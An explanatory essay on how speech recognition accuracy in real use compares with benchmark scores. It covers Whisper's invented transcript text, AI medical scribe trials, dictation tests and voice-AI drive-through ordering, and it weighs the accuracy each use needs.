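A conference talk in 2000 gave the rule of thumb that error rates in real use are typically two to four times those in evaluations. That is a loss of 0.3 to 0.6 nines, which would take 3 to 16 years to recover at speech recognition's longer-run rates of progress.

Few modern measurements test the rule directly. Measuring WER in everyday use requires careful human transcripts of everyday recordings, most of which are private. The nearest substitute is to compare the same systems on a clean standard recording and on something closer to practice. Mansoor and colleagues ran their eleven dictation systems on a well-known passage that 107 people had read aloud in a soundproof studio. WERs were 0.9% to 2.5% on these recordings and 3.7% to 9.8% on the quiet-room dictations, scored against what the reader actually said. Across the systems, WER was 3.8 to 8.9 times as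 high on the dictations, with a median of 4.1.

Those ratios are somewhat inflated, because only the studio scores treated "seven" and "7" as the same word and some systems may have been trained on the passage. With matching scoring rules, most of the ratios would probably fall between two and four. Similarly, the WER of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was 2.9 times as high on Hume's private recordings as on the Artificial Analysis index.

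The old rule therefore still looks reasonable for moving from tidy recordings to ordinary ones, but it fails in difficult conditions, where no single multiplier can predict the WER of every system. When the 107 people whispered the same passage, Zoom's WER rose from 0.9% to 25.0%, while Gemini's rose only from 0.9% to 1.1%.

All of these figures come from test recordings. People who study speech recognition in real use mostly measure other things, such as how often it invents sentences, how long doctors spend on notes, or how many restaurant orders are wrong.

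### Text that nobody said

In speech recognition, a hallucination is fluent text that matches nothing said in the recording. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often OpenAI's Whisper hallucinated. The recordings were interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds each and ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023.

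Invented text tends to change from one run to the next. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added an instruction about softened butter and a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers therefore looked for segments where the April and May transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the real speech, then checked them by hand. They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In 38% of the affected transcripts, the invented text included something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address.

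The true rate was probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that is identical in both runs. Segments from people with aphasia had invented text more often, at 1.7% compared with 1.2% for the other speakers. Pauses are a likely reason, since on average 41% of a segment from someone with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others. Whisper predicts each word from the audio and from the words it has already written, so when the audio contains no speech, it may continue the text from those earlier words alone.

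OpenAI seems to have fixed much of the problem that year. When the researchers reran the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Random variation between runs can't explain the drop, since 125 of the segments had done so in both earlier runs. A further sample of 250 segments contained one new case, which is too few to estimate the remaining rate.

Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev produced no comparable made-up text on the 187 segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the researchers had chosen those segments because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favored the other systems and would have missed any made-up text in their transcripts of other segments.

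By 2026 other systems had the problem too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports tests of several systems on recordings that contained only noise, where the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25% of the files, and a FunASR model did so for 29%. The figure was 4.5% for a new model that had learned to judge how uncertain the sound was.

How often Whisper writes text for recordings without speech depends heavily on the test. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Whisper Large v3 did this for 40% of such recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 87% for the same model in another test. Adjusting the network's internal activity lowered that rate to 27%,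 with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

WER cannot measure this failure. A recording without speech has no reference words, so N is zero and the formula has no value.

### Medical notes

By 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a transcription tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper, according to the Associated Press article *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", and Nabla required doctors to edit and approve each note. But Nabla's tool erased the recordings, so a doctor who later doubted a sentence could not check it against the audio.

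The article's evidence on how often Whisper invents text is mostly anecdotal. One researcher found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer found it in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These rates are much higher than 1.4%, but they are for whole recordings instead of ten-second segments. In the study by Koenecke and colleagues, 312 of 26,280 transcripts contained invented text, or 1.2% per run. At that rate, if cases were independent, the chance of at least one case would be 52% in a ten-minute recording and 99% in an hour-long one. The article also cites the 187 cases from that study, which Schellmann co-wrote, so they are not separate evidence.

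Burke and Schellmann show that many patients were exposed to the risk, but they document no patient whom an invented sentence harmed. Their most worrying medical example is a drug that Whisper made up, "hyperactivated antibiotics", and they do not trace it to a real patient's note. It is still a useful example of how little WER reveals about the seriousness of an error. Here is what different mistakes would add to the WER of a 1,000-word consultation:

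| Mistake | Word errors | Added WER |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping one "um" | 1 | 0.1 points |
| Writing one drug name for another | 1 | 0.1 points |
| Inventing "hyperactivated antibiotics" | 2 | 0.2 points |
| Inventing a ten-word sentence | 10 | 1.0 points |
| Dropping "um" 20 times | 20 | 2.0 points |

A system that drops every "um" would have a higher word error rate than one that makes all three of the dangerous mistakes. Koenecke and colleagues add that readers can often correct an ordinary mishearing. Someone who reads "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins", but an invented quotation has no original wording for the reader to recover.

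#### Trials of AI scribes

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record a visit and draft the doctor's note. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* explains that a scribe, unlike dictation software, interprets the conversation, so it can leave out details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up. An error in the note may therefore come from the speech recognizer or from the language model that writes the summary.

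Four studies measured how much time scribes save:

| Study | Design | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | Randomized trial, two months | −9.5% |
| UCLA, Microsoft's DAX | Same trial | −1.7%, not significant |
| Multistate trial | Clinicians started in a randomized order | −0.36 hours a day |
| Five US institutions | 1,809 adopters compared with 6,772 other clinicians, not randomized | −16 minutes a day, or 10% |
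| Simulated primary care visits | With and without a scribe | −69% |

The UCLA results come from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), which reports a trial with 238 physicians in 14 specialties. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarizes the second trial, which found no loss of note quality. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes the study of five institutions. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* describes the simulation.

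The simulated saving is about seven times the saving in practice, partly because the UCLA physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used it, the saving in those visits was about 32%, still less than half the simulated figure. Benefits, as well as error rates, therefore differ between the laboratory and the field.

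The evidence on accuracy is weaker. When surveyed, UCLA physicians said on average that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says that most of these were omissions or wrong pronouns. The physicians reported one mild safety event in about 15,000 visits with a scribe. This suggests that serious harm is not frequent, but doctors can't report errors they didn't notice.

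The trial was also too small to rule out rare events. Doctors used Nabla's scribe in about 7,000 trial visits. If a serious error occurred once in 10,000 visits, there would be an even chance that none occurred in the trial. The 7 million visits Nabla had already transcribed would contain about 700 such errors.

### Dictation

The dictation study by Mansoor and colleagues is a controlled test, but it copies some features of real use, such as live streaming. The researchers sorted the errors by the stage at which each one appeared:

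- **Recognition.** Zoom and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly the same WER on quiet English, 7.4% and 7.3%. When the reader whispered, Zoom left out 28% of the words and GPT-Live 1%.
- **Formatting.** The best system on quiet English had a WER of 3.9%, but its error rate rose to 8.8% when wrong capitals and punctuation also counted.
- **Language.** With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted version of Whisper lost the other language in 86% to 99% of two-language recordings. Some systems wrote that part in the wrong alphabet or translated it, which leaves no gap for the user to notice.
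- **Audio handling.** An app can discard speech before the recognizer receives it.

The last type of error never shows up when a benchmark feeds complete recordings to a model. Many apps use a voice activity detector, a small model that decides whether anyone is speaking, and send only the parts that it labels as speech. The researchers compared nine ways of running Whisper, including these five:

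| Setup | Quiet WER | Whispered WER | Silent or noise-only clips with text | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted, all audio sent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 6 of 10 | 0.36 s |
| Self-hosted, Silero detector drops silence | 8.0% | 51.4% | 0 of 10 | 0.39 s |
| Self-hosted, TEN detector drops silence | 7.2% | 10.7% | 2 of 10 | 0.40 s |
| OpenAI's live service | 8.2% | 8.9% | 0 of 10 | 0.74 s |
| OpenAI's upload service | 5.5% | 7.7% | 10 of 10 | 1.85 s |

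The Silero detector stopped Whisper from outputting made-up text during silence, but it also misclassified whispering as silence. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 16 whispered messages, but the 107 studio readers showed the same pattern. The WER for their whispered speech was 11.5% when Whisper received all the audio, 38.3% when Silero dropped some of it, and 14.4% with the TEN detector.

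The upload service had the lowest WER in the table, but it was the slowest and did worst on clips without speech, for which it mostly output "you" or "Thank you for watching." A developer choosing by WER alone would pick this service, which might then add a stray sentence to an email when a user paused before speaking.

The only reader of the English messages belonged to the research team, which works for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recognizer. However, the team released its recordings, transcripts and code. The researchers did not watch people dictate, so the study shows which errors appear on the screen but not how many a user would catch.

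### Drive-through orders

McDonald's began testing automated ordering with IBM in 2021 and installed it in more than 100 restaurants. In June 2024 it told franchisees that it would switch the system off by July 26, according to The Washington Times (2024). CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders — for now* reports that some customers found that the system got even simple orders wrong. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* mentions scores of complaints, many on social media. Complaints show what kinds of errors happened but not how often, because few people post videos of correct orders.

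McDonald's has since decided to try again. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) says that the company will introduce a new voice agent in US restaurants starting in 2027. The company puts the agent's accuracy above 90%.

The fried chicken chain Bojangles is a better-documented success. Its system, from Hi Auto, takes more than a million orders a week at nearly 500 restaurants, according to QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026). A news release gave its success rate as 98%. At that rate, the system would still fail on about 20,000 orders a week, but employees can take over.

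Mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, provide some outside support. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase* reports that employees intervened in 3% of the shoppers' orders at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. The rates at Taco Bell and Wendy's are at least ten times the rate at Bojangles, but the difference may reflect the menus and the chains' rules for when employees take over an order as much as the speech recognition.

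A system can also have a low intervention rate without being very accurate. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that orders needing help from employees had fallen by half since January at the chain, whose system had taken more than 11 million orders during the year. Either better recognition or a higher threshold for asking for help would produce such a fall.

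Two studies by the market research firm Intouch Insight measured whether customers received what they ordered. For Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers made 120 visits a year to restaurants with voice AI at three chains, and many more visits to ordinary drive-throughs:

| | AI locations, 2025 | Main study, 2025 | AI locations, 2026 | Main study, 2026 |
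|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct orders | 82.5% | 87% | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Satisfied shoppers | 97% | 91% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Wrong orders at the AI locations fell from 21 to 11, a large improvement, but with so few visits the change falls just short of statistical significance. The 2026 accuracy figure also appears to cover all 120 visits, including 28 in which the AI took no part of the order, so it reflects the work of employees as well as the software.

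In the 2025 study, orders were correct 81% of the time when the AI handled everything and 95% of the time when an employee took over partway through, though the second figure is based on only about 25 orders. Of the wrong AI orders, 62% involved special requests.

Small changes in method can change these figures a lot. Intouch Insight's *AI in Customer Experience* explains that accuracy in an earlier Intouch study was 95% when shoppers believed they were talking to an AI. Shoppers can guess wrong, so that figure does not form a trend with the later two. For 2026, PYMNTS cites a trade magazine's figure that AI completed 40% of observed orders without help at the same three chains, while Intouch Insight counts 77 of 120 visits, or 64%.

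Even so, the 2026 results suggest that these systems can roughly match the accuracy of ordinary service, partly because ordinary service gets about one order in ten wrong. The accuracy measure includes kitchen mistakes, which better speech recognition can't fix. Taking an order is also easier than transcribing it, because mishearing "can I get a" doesn't change the order and the menu limits what the rest can mean. Many orders can therefore still be right even if most sentences contain an error.

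### The accuracy that a use needs

People can find speech recognition useful long before it is accurate enough to trust unchecked. Captions, voice search and automatic meeting notes spread widely while their error rates were far above those of careful human transcribers. In the 2025 drive-through study, shoppers were more satisfied at the AI locations even though more of their orders were wrong, perhaps because service was faster and the technology was new. Mansoor and colleagues cite a 2017 study of phone messages in which speaking was about three times as fast as typing and left only slightly more errors.

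How accurate it has to be depends on what an error costs, how likely the user is to notice it, and how much work it takes to correct. Roughly,

cost per word = v + e × [p × r + (1 − p) × C]

where v is the cost of checking each word, e is the error rate, p is the chance of noticing an error, r is the cost of correcting it and C is the cost of leaving it in. Automation is worthwhile when this total is lower than the cost of having a person do the job.

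| Use | Cost of a missed error | Chance of noticing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | Low | High, the query is on the screen | Repeat it |
| Captions for a hearing viewer | Low | Fairly high | Ignore the error |
| Captions for a deaf viewer | Varies | Low | Hard without hearing the audio |
| Drive-through order | A wrong meal | High if a screen or employee confirms it | Easy before driving away |
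| Medical note | Possibly serious | Depends on the doctor's memory and care | Easy at once, hard after the audio is gone |

The two rows for captions show that the same software can be adequate for one person and unreliable for another. Christian Vogler, a deaf researcher at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf and hard-of-hearing people have no way to identify invented text in captions. Reliability also varies with accent, because a speaker whose words are often transcribed wrongly has a higher e and more to correct.

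Checking a transcript can add as much reliability as years of engineering. If the system gets a share e of the words wrong and the user catches a share p of those errors, a share e × (1 − p) of the words remains wrong. A user who catches 90% of the errors therefore cuts the error rate tenfold, which adds one nine to the system's reliability. But users probably catch some kinds of errors more often than others. A garbled word is easy to notice, while a wrong digit in a phone number, like those in Voice Code Bench, looks as plausible as the right one.

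Wade Roush, a podcast producer who used automatic transcription every day, wrote in Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?* (2020) that correcting a 94% accurate transcript could take almost as long as typing it from scratch. He wanted an improvement of only one or two percentage points in accuracy.

A simple calculation shows why that would help. Suppose that typing 100 words from a recording takes 150 seconds, listening to them takes 40 seconds, and each correction takes 17 seconds. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce Roush's experience at a WER of 6%:

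| WER | Time to check and correct 100 words | Share of typing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 210 seconds | 140% |
| 6% | 142 seconds | 95% |
| 4% | 108 seconds | 72% |
| 1% | 57 seconds | 38% |
| 0.1% | 42 seconds | 28% |

Reducing the word error rate from 6% to 4% saves about a quarter of the work. Reducing it from 10% to 1% saves 153 seconds, but going from 1% to 0.1% saves only 15 more, because most of the remaining time is spent listening. For someone who checks every word, each further tenfold reduction is therefore worth much less than the one before. Later reductions save much time only if they make the transcript reliable enough to use without checking.

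Some systems now meet Roush's request, at least for dictation. Gemini's best setting had a WER of 3.9% in the dictation test. Podcasts are closer to the long recordings on the Open ASR Leaderboard, where the best average WER in March 2026 was 7.3%, although those recordings may be harder to transcribe than a well-produced interview.

The mistakes have also changed. The services Roush used transcribed "iOS" as "ayahuasca", which a proofreader would spot at once. When a newer system invents a sentence that fits the conversation, the proofreader may have to check the recording to catch it.
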